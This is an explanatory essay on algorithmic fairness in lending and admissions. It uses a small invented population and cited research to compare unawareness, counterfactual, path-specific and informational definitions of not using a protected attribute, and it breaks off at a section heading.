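# What it means for a decision not to use an attribute: direct, causal, path-specific and informational definitions

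## The question, a worked example and the tools needed

Laws and company policies forbid using certain attributes of a person, such as race, sex or religion, in decisions about loans, jobs and other opportunities. The United States adopted such a rule for credit in the 1970s with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Before then, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), credit managers openly relied on their own "judgment" of applicants, and women typically had to find a male co-signer. The Act barred lenders from relying on sex or marital status, and later on race, nationality, religion, age and the receipt of public assistance. Predictive models now inform many lending and hiring decisions, and an organisation that runs one may say that the model "does not use" the forbidden attribute.

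Goldman Sachs made a statement of this kind in November 2019. The bank set the credit limits for the Apple Card, which Apple had launched that August. The software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his limit was 20 times his wife's, although the couple shared their assets and her credit score was higher. Carey Halio, the chief executive of the retail bank, replied, "We have not and never will make decisions based on factors like gender" (MacRumors, 2019). Halio added that the bank did not know an applicant's gender or marital status during the application. Wieczner and Morris (2019) report in *The Apple Card’s Algorithm Goes Both Ways on Women’s Credit Limits* that Halio also said many people with surprisingly low limits had little credit history of their own because their existing cards were supplementary cards under a spouse's account.

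Halio's denial and explanation can both be true. A bank that never sees an applicant's sex still sees a short credit history, and if wives hold supplementary cards more often than husbands do, sex affects the limit through that history. Wieczner and Morris thought something like this might have happened, although the anecdotes were mixed. Wieczner received a limit of $20,000, while Wieczner's husband received one of $7,500. The New York State Department of Financial Services later analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants. It found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it reported no evidence of unlawful discrimination. That comparison does not measure how often women and men have equivalent credit characteristics.

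Suppose, then, that a lender announces that its system does not use an applicant's group. The sentence has four readings:

- No direct input: the decision rule does not take the group as one of its inputs.
- No counterfactual effect: the applicant would have received the same decision had they belonged to the other group.
- No effect along disallowed paths: the group does not influence the decision by any route that counts as illegitimate.
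- No statistical information: learning the decision does not help anyone guess the group.

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) discusses the direct, causal and path-specific definitions under the names unawareness, counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness. Its running example is a college that admits students on test scores. Race may affect the schooling a child gets, and schooling affects the score, so even if the college looks only at scores, its decisions can still depend on race indirectly. An admissions committee might accept the influence that runs through real academic preparation but reject the influence that runs through access to test coaching. The path-specific definition therefore requires someone to decide which paths are legitimate, and no dataset contains that decision. The informational definition does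 not refer to causes.

### An example population

A small invented population lets us check claims about these readings by counting. A fair coin sets each applicant's attribute A to 0 or 1, placing them in group 0 or group 1, and no other trait of the applicant influences A. Income is high with probability 0.6 if A = 0 and 0.4 if A = 1. Each applicant lives in one of two neighbourhoods, and the neighbourhood N matches A with probability 0.8. Within each group, income and neighbourhood are independent. On average, 1,000 applicants divide up as follows.

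| | High income, N = 0 | High income, N = 1 | Low income, N = 0 | Low income, N = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A = 0 | 240 | 60 | 160 | 40 |
| A = 1 | 40 | 160 | 60 | 240 |

The lender's decision, D, is to approve or refuse. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, point out that fairness research often reduces lending to this choice, whereas real lenders also set terms (the Apple Card dispute was mostly about credit limits). The simplest rule approves everyone with a high income and refuses everyone else. It approves 300 of the 500 applicants in group 0 (60%) and 200 of the 500 in group 1 (40%).

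The example includes neighbourhood because it predicts the group: a lender that never asked for A could guess it from N and be right four times out of five. A proxy is an input that the rules permit but that predicts A well enough to stand in for it. Real proxies can be harder to spot than a postcode. In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2025), in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, described a model used by Earnest Operations that took as an input the average loan default rate at the applicant's college or university. The office alleged that this variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. It also alleged that Earnest automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status, which is direct use of an attribute. Earnest agreed to give up both practices.

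### Causal diagrams, interventions and counterfactuals

A causal diagram shows each variable as a point and has an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly influences the second. For the lender that approves on income alone, the diagram has three arrows: A → income, A → N and income → D. It has no arrow from A to D, because the rule does not read A. It has no arrow from N to D either, and none between income and N.

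Income is a mediator in this diagram because A affects income and income affects the decision, D. Under the income rule, A influences D only through income. Neighbourhood becomes a mediator only if the lender takes it into account, which adds the arrow N → D.

The attribute A is also a common cause of income and neighbourhood, and a common cause makes its effects correlated even when neither influences the other. In the table, 280 of the 500 people in neighbourhood 0 have high incomes (56%), against 220 of the 500 in neighbourhood 1 (44%). This difference disappears within each group, since 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 have high incomes in both neighbourhoods. The difference is therefore not evidence that living in neighbourhood 0 raises a person's earnings.

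An intervention sets a variable from outside and lets everything downstream of it respond as usual. In a diagram, it removes the arrows into that variable (Wang, Richardson and Robins 2025, *Causal Inference*). Suppose a government moves all 1,000 applicants to neighbourhood 0. This deletes the arrow A → N and leaves incomes unchanged, so 50% of the people now in neighbourhood 0 have high incomes, compared with 56% of those who lived there before the move. Observing that someone lives in neighbourhood 0 is a reason to raise an estimate of their income, but moving them there does not change what they earn.

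The example uses a coin to set A so that no arrows lead into it and, for A itself, observing and intervening give the same answer. The income rule would approve 60% of applicants if they all belonged to group 0 and 40% if they all belonged to group 1. The average effect of A on the decision is therefore 20 percentage points, which equals the difference between the two groups' observed approval rates. Outside the example, even stating the intervention is difficult. Nilforoshan and colleagues warn that anyone who treats race as a cause has to specify what changing a person's race would consist of. One way to avoid this problem is to change only what the decision-maker perceives, such as the name on a job application.

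A counterfactual is a question about a particular person, given what actually happened to that person. Suppose the lender refused an applicant in group 1 who has a low income. Would the lender have approved her had she been in group 0? Her low income is evidence about her, so the probability is not necessarily 0.6, the approval rate in group 0. How much her income matters depends on something the example has not yet specified.

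Here are three ways to complete it. Each applicant may have a fixed amount of luck, with a high income going to those in the top 60% for luck in group 0 but only the top 40% in group 1. Our applicant is then in the bottom 60%, and a third of the people in that range would have had a high income in group 0, so the answer is one in three. Alternatively, a person's luck in one group may be unrelated to the luck they would have had in the other, in which case the answer is 0.6 after all. Or the traits that hold people back in group 1 may be exactly the ones that help in group 0, in which case she would certainly have been approved.

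All three versions produce the same table, the same approval rates and the same results under any intervention on A, so more data would not distinguish them. Wang and colleagues make the general point that counterfactual quantities depend on how one person's outcomes under different conditions are related. Even a randomised experiment cannot reveal this, because nobody experiences more than one of them. So the second reading of the lender's sentence, as a claim about this applicant, can require an assumption about how her income came about, in addition to any facts about the lender.

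### Mutual information

The fourth reading needs a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The usual measure is the reduction in uncertainty, counted in bits. *Information Theory* (Ghahramani, 2000) gives the example of a dinner guest who has lost the number of a friend's apartment in a building with 32 apartments. The guest could find the apartment with five well-chosen yes-or-no questions, so the uncertainty is 5 bits. A neighbour then says that the friend lives on the top floor, which has eight apartments. Three questions would now be enough, so the neighbour has conveyed 2 bits of information.

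When the possibilities are not equally likely, the uncertainty about a variable (its entropy, H) is the sum of −p log₂ p over its possible values, where p is the probability of each value. Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. For the group and the decision,

I(A; D) = H(A) − H(A | D),

where the last term is the uncertainty about A that remains, on average, once one knows D. Latham and Roudi (2009), in *Mutual information*, note that the quantity is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, and that it picks up every kind of dependence between them.

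Now apply this to the lender that approves on high income alone. Before the decision, A is a coin flip, so H(A) = 1 bit. Of the 500 applicants whom the lender approves, 300 belong to group 0, so somebody who hears of an approval should put the chance of group 0 at 0.6. Of the 500 whom it refuses, 300 belong to group 1, so a refusal shifts the odds equally far the other way. The remaining uncertainty is the same in both cases:

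−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.971 bits.

The decision therefore reveals 1 − 0.971, or about 0.029 bits, about the applicant's group.

These 0.029 bits give very little information about one person. Guessing group 0 after every approval and group 1 after every refusal would be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for blind guessing. But they also correspond to an acceptance gap (the difference between the two groups' approval rates) of 20 percentage points, which few people would call negligible in a lender. We therefore need to work out what gap a small number of bits allows before treating it as reassuring.

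Mutual information is also symmetric, so the decision carries as much information about the group as the group does about the decision. Its value does not depend on whether one causes the other. Income and neighbourhood, for example, share about 0.010 bits in this population only because A influences both.

### Explanations as bottlenecks

Some systems split a decision between two components. An encoder reads the whole application and writes an explanation, E, and a second component decides from E alone. This arrangement is a bottleneck, because the application can affect the decision only through E.

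The explanation might be a paragraph of text or a list of values. In a concept bottleneck model, it is a list of values for named concepts that people can understand. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) write such a model as f(x) = g(h(x)) in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*. The function h turns the input x into predicted concepts, and g turns those concepts into an output, so the output depends on x only through the concepts. In the lending example, h would take in everything on the form, including the applicant's income and neighbourhood, and might output the single entry "income: high", which is all that g would receive.

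A model that writes a reason next to its decision can produce paperwork that looks the same as a bottleneck's, but its deciding component still has access to the application. In a causal diagram, the bottleneck is the chain application → E → D, while the model that merely gives reasons has a second arrow, application → D, that bypasses the explanation. Given two applicants with high incomes, one from each neighbourhood, this model can approve the first, refuse the second because of where she lives, and write "insufficient income" under the refusal. If a bottleneck's encoder writes "income: high" for both, the deciding component receives identical inputs and cannot treat the applicants differently, except by chance if it makes random choices.

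A bottleneck would appeal to anyone who has to check a claim of non-use. It is hard to show that a large model did not use an attribute, because the attribute could have entered at any point in the computation. Hansson complained that the Apple Card's customer service could not explain the card's algorithm, and suggested that it was a "black box". When the New York State Department of Financial Services asked, Goldman Sachs did identify the factors behind its decision on each person who had complained to the regulator, including credit score, income, indebtedness and missed payments, and the department found no unlawful factor among them. But the bank gave those explanations after the decisions were made, and a list of factors that mattered does not by itself exclude others. In a bottleneck, E exists before the decision and contains all the information available to the deciding component.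 An auditor could read this short document instead of examining a complicated model, find no mention of the applicant's group or neighbourhood, and certify that the decision used neither.

Whether an auditor may draw that conclusion depends on what E can contain besides its stated meaning. Even an accurate "income: high" reveals something about A, because income itself does. The encoder may also put in more than it appears to, which researchers including Makonnen and colleagues call leakage. For example, it could write "income: high" for applicants from one neighbourhood and "high income" for applicants from the other. A human reader would see the same fact both times, but the component that decides could learn to tell the neighbourhoods apart by word order.

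## The input and causal definitions: no direct input, no counterfactual effect, no effect along disallowed paths

Suppose the lender adds a condition to its rule and now approves only applicants who have a high income and live in neighbourhood 0. It approves 240 of the 500 applicants in group 0 (48%) and 40 of the 500 in group 1 (8%). Like the old rule, the new one does not take the group as an input. Whether the lender still "does not use" the group depends on the definition, and the answer differs among the three definitions that concern inputs and causes.

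### No direct input

Researchers call a simple version of the first reading "fairness through unawareness." *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines it as making decisions without explicitly using the protected attribute, A. An auditor checks this by looking for an input that records A.

A list of inputs can mislead in either direction. A program may receive A and ignore it, or the application form may omit A while the program fetches it from another database. The second version of the definition therefore concerns what the program does. Write the decision as d(a, x), where a is the applicant's group and x is everything else that the program receives. The program has no direct input from A if

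d(0, x) = d(1, x) for every possible x.

A program with no access to A satisfies this trivially. A program with access must satisfy it for every possible x, so one that treated the two groups differently only at incomes above $10 million would fail, even if nobody that rich had ever applied. In that case, the lender's past decisions would not reveal the failure.

Computer scientists call this kind of condition noninterference. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced it in 1982 as the requirement that one group of users' actions have no effect on what another group can see. For a single program, *Predicate Pairing for Program Verification* (2017) divides the variables into private and public, and requires that the public outputs depend only on the public inputs. Treating A as private and everything else as public gives the equation above.

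The same paper gives a short program that fails the requirement. It has a private number, high, and a public number, low. While high is at least 1, the program repeatedly subtracts 1 from it and copies the result into low. If high starts at 3, low becomes 2, then 1, then 0. If high starts at 0, low keeps its original value. So someone who set low to 5 and later found it at 0 would know that high had started at 1 or more, but not its exact value.

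An advantage of this definition is that a single proof can cover all inputs. *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) matches noninterference with fairness through unawareness and notes that KeY, a tool that proves properties of programs from their code, can establish it. In the paper's example, equal approval rates for the two groups also follow, but this requires the other inputs to be statistically independent of the group. Income and neighbourhood are not independent of it, and the lender's new rule has an acceptance gap of 40 percentage points even though it satisfies noninterference.

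### No counterfactual effect

*A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) describes a 27-year-old applicant with an income of 65K and a 60% chance of getting a loan, and raises the question of whether the chance would have been the same for a woman. One way to answer it is to test for direct input, by changing only the gender entry and running the program again. But if the applicant had been a woman, other entries in the record might also have been different, and the second reading of the lender's statement takes those changes into account.

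Kusner and colleagues state it formally with the help of background factors, U, which are the things about a person that none of the variables in the model causes. In the lending example, these include the luck that helps to determine a person's income. A decision rule is counterfactually fair if, for every applicant with attribute a and other recorded traits x,

P(D_{A←a}(U) = d | X = x, A = a) = P(D_{A←a′}(U) = d | X = x, A = a)

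for every decision d and every other value a′ that the attribute could take. The symbol D_{A←a′}(U) stands for the decision that a person with background U would have received if A had been a′. Everything after the vertical bar describes the actual person and is the same on both sides. In words, given what we know about this applicant, the chance of each decision would have been the same had they belonged to the other group.

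The calculation has three steps. It concerns a woman in group 1 who has a low income and lives in neighbourhood 1, and whom the lender has refused. It assumes that each person has a fixed amount of luck with income and an independent, fixed amount of luck with neighbourhoods.

1. Infer her background factors. Since she has a low income in group 1, her income luck is in the bottom 60%. Since she lives in neighbourhood 1, her neighbourhood luck is in the range, covering 80% of people, that leads members of group 1 to live there.
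2. Change A from 1 to 0, leaving her luck as it was.
3. Recompute everything that depends on A. As in the earlier calculation with fixed luck, her chance of a high income in group 0 would have been one in three. Three quarters of those with neighbourhood luck in her range would have lived in neighbourhood 0. Her chance of approval would have been 1/3 × 3/4, or one in four.

Her actual chance was zero, so the rule is not counterfactually fair. The one-in-four figure depends on the assumption about luck. If people's luck in one group were unrelated to their luck in the other, her chance would have been 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. But the rule fails under any assumption about luck, because changing everyone's group from 1 to 0 would raise the approval rate from 8% to 48%, which requires some people's decisions to change.

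An average effect of zero does not imply that the attribute has no effect on any individual. Kusner and colleagues point out that a zero average is compatible with strong discrimination against half the population and equally strong discrimination in favour of the other half. They therefore define fairness for individuals, even though this requires assumptions that no experiment can fully test.

The lender's original rule, which approved everyone with a high income, also fails, because A affects income. The simplest way to pass is to use only variables that A does not affect, but the application form in the example has none. A rule may use an effect of A only if the influence of A cancels out, as in an example from Kusner and colleagues. A car insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one group also tend to prefer red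 cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In the simplest version, a driver's taste for red cars is X = A + U, where U is aggressiveness. An insurer that sees only X will overcharge the group that likes red. An insurer that also sees A can calculate X − A, which equals U, and base the premium on that. If the driver had belonged to the other group, X and A would have changed by the same amount, so the premium would have been the same. The insurer here has to use A as an input to ensure that A has no counterfactual effect.

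Kusner and colleagues also used the method to predict first-year grades from survey data on 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They assumed that race and sex had affected every available predictor, so they could not use test scores and earlier grades directly. One model instead estimated a hidden variable, "knowledge", that was independent of race and sex. The other used only the part of each score that race and sex did not predict. These two counterfactually fair models had typical (root-mean-square) errors of 0.929 and 0.918, a modest loss of accuracy compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the variables and 0.894 for one that left out only race and sex. When the researchers simulated changing the students' race, the predictions of the model that left out only race and sex changed. Changing sex hardly affected them, because the fitted causal model contained only a weak effect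 of sex on grades and scores. These conclusions assume that the causal model is correct.

### Effects along particular paths

Counterfactual fairness counts every influence of A on the decision as unfair. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, consider this too strict for many cases, such as Berkeley's graduate admissions, where women were rejected more often because they applied to more competitive departments. Our lender might likewise defend using income, whatever caused the income gap, but concede that it should not judge people by their neighbourhood. The third reading requires a way to measure A's influence along each path separately.

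The basic tools come from Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first presented in 2001. Let M be a mediator and let D(a, M(a′)) be the decision a person would receive if A were a but M had the value it would have taken under a′. With group 0 as the starting point, the average effects of moving to group 1 are:

- natural direct effect = E[D(1, M(0))] − E[D(0, M(0))]
- natural indirect effect = E[D(0, M(1))] − E[D(0, M(0))]

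E stands for the average over the population. For the direct effect, we change the group but keep the mediator at the value it would have had without that change. For the indirect effect, we keep the group the same but give the mediator the value it would have had if the group had changed. In Pearl's hiring example, which takes men as the baseline, the direct effect is the change in men's hiring if employers treated their applications as though women had sent them. The indirect effect is the change if men instead acquired women's qualifications.

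Pearl also defines a controlled direct effect, which holds the mediator at a value that the investigator picks. The condition d(0, x) = d(1, x) means that there is no controlled direct effect at any values of the other inputs. This is stricter than having no natural direct effect. Suppose a lender refuses members of group 1 who hold a supplementary credit card and otherwise ignores the group. A man in group 0 has no such card but would have had one in group 1. If his group changed and his cards did not, the lender would still approve him, so the natural direct effect for him is zero. But the rule does use the group, because if he had a card, changing his group from 0 to 1 would lead the lender to refuse him.

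For the rule "approve if income is high and N = 0", the direct effect of A is zero because A is not an input to the rule. A affects the decision only through income and neighbourhood (N). A path-specific effect measures what happens when A changes along one of these paths while the mediator on the other stays as it would have been at A's starting value. In this population, income and neighbourhood are independent within each group and neither affects the other, so we can multiply their probabilities to get the approval rate for each combination of A's values along the two paths.

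| | Neighbourhood as in group 0 | Neighbourhood as in group 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income as in group 0 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 |
| Income as in group 1 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 |

The total effect of moving A from 0 to 1 is 0.08 − 0.48 = −0.40. The effect through neighbourhood alone is 0.12 − 0.48 = −0.36, and the effect through income alone is 0.32 − 0.48 = −0.16. These two add up to −0.52.

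The sum is too large because the lender refuses anyone who fails either of the rule's two conditions, and some people would fail both. Take 100 people in group 0, of whom the lender approves 48, and assume fixed luck again. If they had the neighbourhoods of group 1, 36 of the 48 would lose their approval. If they had the incomes of group 1, 16 would lose it. The sum counts the 12 people in both sets twice, so the total loss is 36 + 16 − 12 = 40.

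Path effects add up to the total effect if one makes the changes in sequence. Changing neighbourhoods first has an effect of −0.36, and then changing incomes has a further effect of −0.04. If incomes change first, the effects are −0.16 for incomes and −0.24 for neighbourhoods. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) uses a decomposition of this kind, in which the second effect has a different baseline from the first. The effect through income can therefore be −0.16 or −0.04, depending on the order. Pearl shows that the order makes no difference in linear models, where each mediator adds a fixed amount to the outcome regardless of the others, but a rule that joins conditions with "and" is not linear. A lender that reports "the share of the gap due to income" therefore has to say which neighbourhood values it used.

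Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination as an effect of the attribute along disallowed paths, and leave the choice of paths to people who know the field. For example, a fitness test may justify men and women having different chances of a construction job but not of an accounting job. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, discuss a lender very like ours. In their diagram, race affects loans directly and also through postcode and income. They count the direct effect as direct discrimination and the effect through postcode as indirect discrimination, but accept the effect through income as explainable. They report discrimination only if an effect exceeds a chosen threshold, such as five percentage points. By that standard, our lender's new rule discriminates indirectly, because the effect through neighbourhood is 36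 points.

Chiappa and Gillam apply the idea to individuals. They count a decision as fair to a person if that person would have received the same decision had their attribute been different along the unfair paths only. Their method corrects a variable that A has affected unfairly instead of discarding it. Suppose our lender wants to keep its neighbourhood rule but remove the influence of A on neighbourhood. For each member of group 1, it would estimate which neighbourhood that person would have lived in had they been in group 0, and use that in place of the real one. Holding each person's luck fixed, those in neighbourhood 1 would have had a three-in-four chance of living in neighbourhood 0, and those already in neighbourhood 0 would have lived there anyway. The approval rate for group 1 rises from 8% to 32%. The remaining gap of 16 points comes entirely through income, which the lender considers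 a legitimate path. The lender has to know each applicant's group to make this correction.

### Proxies and resolving variables

Judging every path separately becomes laborious as diagrams grow. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, suggest labelling variables instead. A resolving variable is one that A influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A proxy, in their sense, is an effect of A that we have decided should not influence the decision. (A variable that predicts A without being caused by it would not count.)

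A sceptic objects to every path from A to the decision unless it passes through a resolving variable, while someone with what Kilbertus and colleagues call the benevolent viewpoint accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy. If income is a resolving variable and neighbourhood is a proxy, both will accept the rule "approve if income is high" and object to the rule that adds neighbourhood. They disagree about variables with neither label. For example, if Apple Card decisions had depended on the length of an applicant's credit history, and sex had affected that history, the sceptic would have asked for a justification and the benevolent observer would not have objected.

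Kilbertus and colleagues then propose intervening on the proxy instead of on A. A rule is free of proxy discrimination if setting everyone's proxy to one value or another does not change the distribution of decisions. Our lender's new rule would approve 500 of the 1,000 applicants if they were all moved to neighbourhood 0, and none if they were all moved to neighbourhood 1. We can work this out without asking what it would mean to change anyone's group.

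Deleting the proxy from the inputs is enough if the proxy does not affect any of the remaining inputs. Otherwise it can still affect the decision through them. Suppose, contrary to our example, that living in neighbourhood 1 lowers a person's income by some fixed amount. A score that depends on income alone then penalises people for living there. The lender can avoid this by adding the lost amount back before calculating the score, but to do so it needs to know the person's neighbourhood.

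### What the definitions require, and when data are not enough

The three definitions demand increasing amounts of knowledge and give different verdicts on the two lending rules.

| Definition | What an auditor needs | Approve if income is high | Approve if income is high and N = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No direct input | The code | Pass | Pass |
| No counterfactual effect | The rule, plus a causal model of how A affects its inputs | Fail | Fail |
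| No effect along disallowed paths (here, through neighbourhood) | The rule, a causal model and a decision about which paths to allow | Pass | Fail |

Data on applicants and their outcomes cannot replace the causal model. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that even when everyone agrees on the resolving variables, no test based only on the joint distribution can always determine whether a predictor has an unresolved path from A. Their proof uses two causal diagrams that produce the same joint distribution, though only one contains such a path.

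Even with the right diagram, the size of a path effect may remain unknown. A quantity is identifiable if all causal models with the same diagram and the same observable probabilities give it the same value (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020, *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*). The figure of −0.36 for our lender is identifiable because it combines the incomes of people actually in group 0 with the neighbourhoods of people actually in group 1, and the lender has records of both.

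The effect would stop being identifiable if income and neighbourhood shared a hidden cause, such as family wealth. We would then need to know how many of the people who would have a high income in group 0 would live in neighbourhood 0 if they were in group 1. Nobody belongs to both groups, so no record contains the answer, and we could no longer calculate it by multiplying the separate rates. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (2025) shows that identification fails in this way in a medical model where two mediators have hidden common causes. An automated lender knows its own decision rule, so unlike a hospital studying its doctors, it doesn't need to worry about hidden factors that affect both the mediators and the decision.

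A second obstacle arises even when there are no hidden common causes. In a modified example, income depends only on neighbourhood, with 70% of people in neighbourhood 0 and 30% in neighbourhood 1 having a high income. Now A affects neighbourhood, and neighbourhood affects the decision both directly and through income. The lender regards the direct use of neighbourhood as illegitimate but still defends its use of income. To isolate the disallowed path, we need the approval rate when the rule uses the neighbourhood a person would have had in group 1, while their income depends on the neighbourhood they would have had in group 0. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) explains that a variable in this position has to behave as though A had one value along one path and the other value along the other path.

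The effect along the disallowed path depends on how the neighbourhood each person would live in as a member of group 0 is related to the one they would live in as a member of group 1. If everyone who would live in neighbourhood 0 as a member of group 1 would also live there as a member of group 0, the approval rate is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. If the two neighbourhoods are unrelated, it is 0.124. If everyone who would live in neighbourhood 0 as a member of group 1 would live in neighbourhood 1 as a member of group 0, it is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The starting rate is 0.56, so the effect is −0.42, −0.436 or −0.50. All three cases produce the same data.

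Zhang and colleagues give the general rule, known as the recanting witness criterion. Observational data do not identify the effect if a disallowed path and an allowed path follow the same route from A to another variable and then separate on the way to the decision. Otherwise the effect is identified, provided that there are no hidden common causes. The normative choice of which paths to disallow can therefore determine whether the effect can be measured. If the lender in the altered example disallows every path through neighbourhood, including the one that continues through income, the calculation no longer requires neighbourhood to take two values at once, and the effect is −0.42. *PopResume* (2026), which estimates path-specific effects for AI models that screen résumés, uses formulas in which each set of mediators responds to only one value of the attribute.

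Some researchers disagree about what to do when an effect is not identifiable. Zhang and colleagues proposed a repair, which Nabi and Shpitser consider ad hoc. Nabi and Shpitser argue that the problem has no solution without further assumptions, and they would rather admit failure until a better method appears than apply a correction that may leave the discrimination in place. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) instead calculates the range of values compatible with the data.

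### Whether a person's group is something one can switch

Both causal definitions compare a person with the same person in another group. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that for sex and race this comparison rests on a mistake about what the groups are. They dispute modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal diagram represents a separate mechanism that could be changed without changing the others. Every path-specific effect relies on this assumption. For example, we got our figure of −0.36 by giving people the neighbourhoods of group 1 and assuming that group membership otherwise works as before.

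They begin with religion. Suppose someone draws arrows from "Catholic" to belief in papal infallibility and to attendance at Sunday Mass. It is easy to describe one Catholic who skips Mass. But suppose all Catholics stopped going to Mass and went to Saturday services at a temple instead. Under modularity, "Catholic" would keep its meaning and all its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find this implausible because the beliefs and practices are part of what makes someone a Catholic, a relation they call constitutive rather than causal. Similarly, the two hydrogen atoms in a water molecule are part of it rather than causes of it, and removing one leaves a hydroxide ion, not water that has lost one of its effects.

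They think sex works the same way. A diagram of university admissions might have one arrow from sex to choice of department and another from sex to the decision. They argue that in a society that regards mathematics as a male subject, this association is part of the social meaning of being a man or a woman. A model that separates sex from choice of department treats sex as a bodily trait with no social meaning, but that social meaning is what makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong.

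According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, Pearl answered earlier critics of modularity by saying that we can reason about an intervention even if it is not physically possible. They respond that social categories pose a different problem, because trying to change the category turns it into something else, and nobody knows what effects the new thing would have. Kusner and colleagues offer another defence, treating "changing a person's race" as shorthand for a combination of more specific changes, each of which might be feasible although all of them together are not. For instance, experiments that randomise the names on job applications change one component, the employer's perception of race. Kilbertus and colleagues avoid the problem by intervening on proxies.

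These defences work better for some definitions than for others. The no-direct-input definition hardly needs one, because it involves changing a program's input rather than a person. Interventions on perceived race or on a postcode also have a clear enough meaning to guide an experiment, though Hu and Kohler-Hausmann dispute the usual interpretation of experiments with names. Full counterfactual fairness is the hardest to defend, because it depends on everything that would have been different in a person's life. If a change of race is shorthand for a list of specific changes, anyone applying the definition has to specify them.

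Hu's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (Phenomenal World, 2019) shows how much can depend on that list. Jamal, a Black student with a 3.7 grade average at a predominantly Black high school, applies for a job. To find out whether the employer treated him fairly, we need to compare him with a white counterpart, Greg. Greg could have the same 3.7 at the same school, a 3.9 at that school to allow for its average gap between Black and white students, or a 3.82 at a predominantly white school nearby, in line with the national gap. These gaps are equally real, so the facts don't determine which Greg to use. Hu concludes that people first judge which outcomes are unjust and then draw the causal diagram to match, so the causal model adds little to their judgment.

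I do not need to settle that dispute to draw a practical consequence from it.

A lender that claims to have passed a counterfactual test should state which comparison it used, because another comparison equally grounded in fact might have given a different result.

### Whether causally fair policies make everyone worse off

Nilforoshan and colleagues grant the counterfactuals but object to the policies that result. They consider a college with a limited number of places. Its decision-makers all want to admit students who will graduate, and differ only in how much extra value, if any, they place on admitting students from an underrepresented group. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if there is another policy, within the same limit on places, that every decision-maker prefers.

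In a simulation with 100,000 hypothetical applicants, every causally fair policy that the researchers examined was dominated by another policy that would have given the college both more graduates and more students from the underrepresented group. The best policy that satisfied counterfactual fairness was a lottery in which every applicant had the same chance of admission, regardless of test scores.

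Under counterfactual fairness, the applicant with the highest chance of admission must have a chance equal to the average chance of the people this applicant might have been in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if everything in it equals the maximum. So if the applicant might have had any test score in the other group, everyone in that group has the maximum chance. Applying the definition to that group's members gives everyone else the same chance, so admission is a lottery.

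The same thing can happen to our lender. Suppose it sees only group and income, and that people's luck in the two groups is unrelated. Anyone might then have had either income in the other group, so only a lottery is counterfactually fair. The same is true if luck is fixed, though showing this takes a slightly longer calculation. But if the traits that hold people back in group 1 are exactly the ones that help in group 0, it is also counterfactually fair to approve people with high incomes in group 0 and people with low incomes in group 1. Each person would get the same decision in either group, but few lenders would want to use this rule.

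A more natural exception arises when changing the group shifts every applicant's test score by the same amount. The college can then set group thresholds that differ by that amount and still satisfy the definition. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform shifts to be rare. They also note that adding a trait unrelated to race, such as age, would let the college replace the lottery with admission by age alone, which would be little better.

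Their general theorem says that policies satisfying counterfactual or path-specific fairness are strongly Pareto dominated for almost every distribution of applicants. It requires that decision-makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants within each group, and that each group include some applicants worth admitting. The value of applicants must vary continuously, without large numbers of people tied at the same value, so the theorem does not cover our four-cell lending population. The theorem also places technical conditions on the traits that the fairness definition holds fixed. In its mathematical sense, "almost every" allows exceptions, but a distribution drawn at random would have no chance of being one.

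The theorem does not establish how large the loss from a causally fair policy is, and it could be small. The theorem also does not cover people who care about how a decision is made as well as who gets in, such as someone who thinks it wrong for race to affect admissions and would accept fewer students graduating to prevent it. Nilforoshan and colleagues favour judging policies by their expected outcomes, and for readers who agree, the result is a strong reason not to impose causal definitions as constraints.

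The policies that do better may also conflict with the first reading of the lender's statement. Nilforoshan and colleagues show that the efficient policies set a threshold for each group, and these thresholds can differ. A college or lender that has promised not to use the group as an input could not apply different thresholds.

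## The informational definition and how the definitions come apart

The fourth reading of the lender's statement, no statistical information, requires the decision to be independent of the attribute. For a choice between approval and refusal, this means that

P(approve | A = 0) = P(approve | A = 1).

Researchers call this demographic parity. An auditor can check it with a list of decisions and the applicants' groups, without the lender's code or a causal diagram. The income rule fails demographic parity because it produces an acceptance gap of 20 percentage points.

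When there are more than two possible decisions, a decision can reveal a person's group even if the average decision is the same in every group. A lender might give everyone in group 0 a credit limit of $10,000, and give half of group 1 a limit of $5,000 and the other half $15,000. Both groups average $10,000, but anyone who knew a person's limit would know their group.

### Parity among comparable applicants

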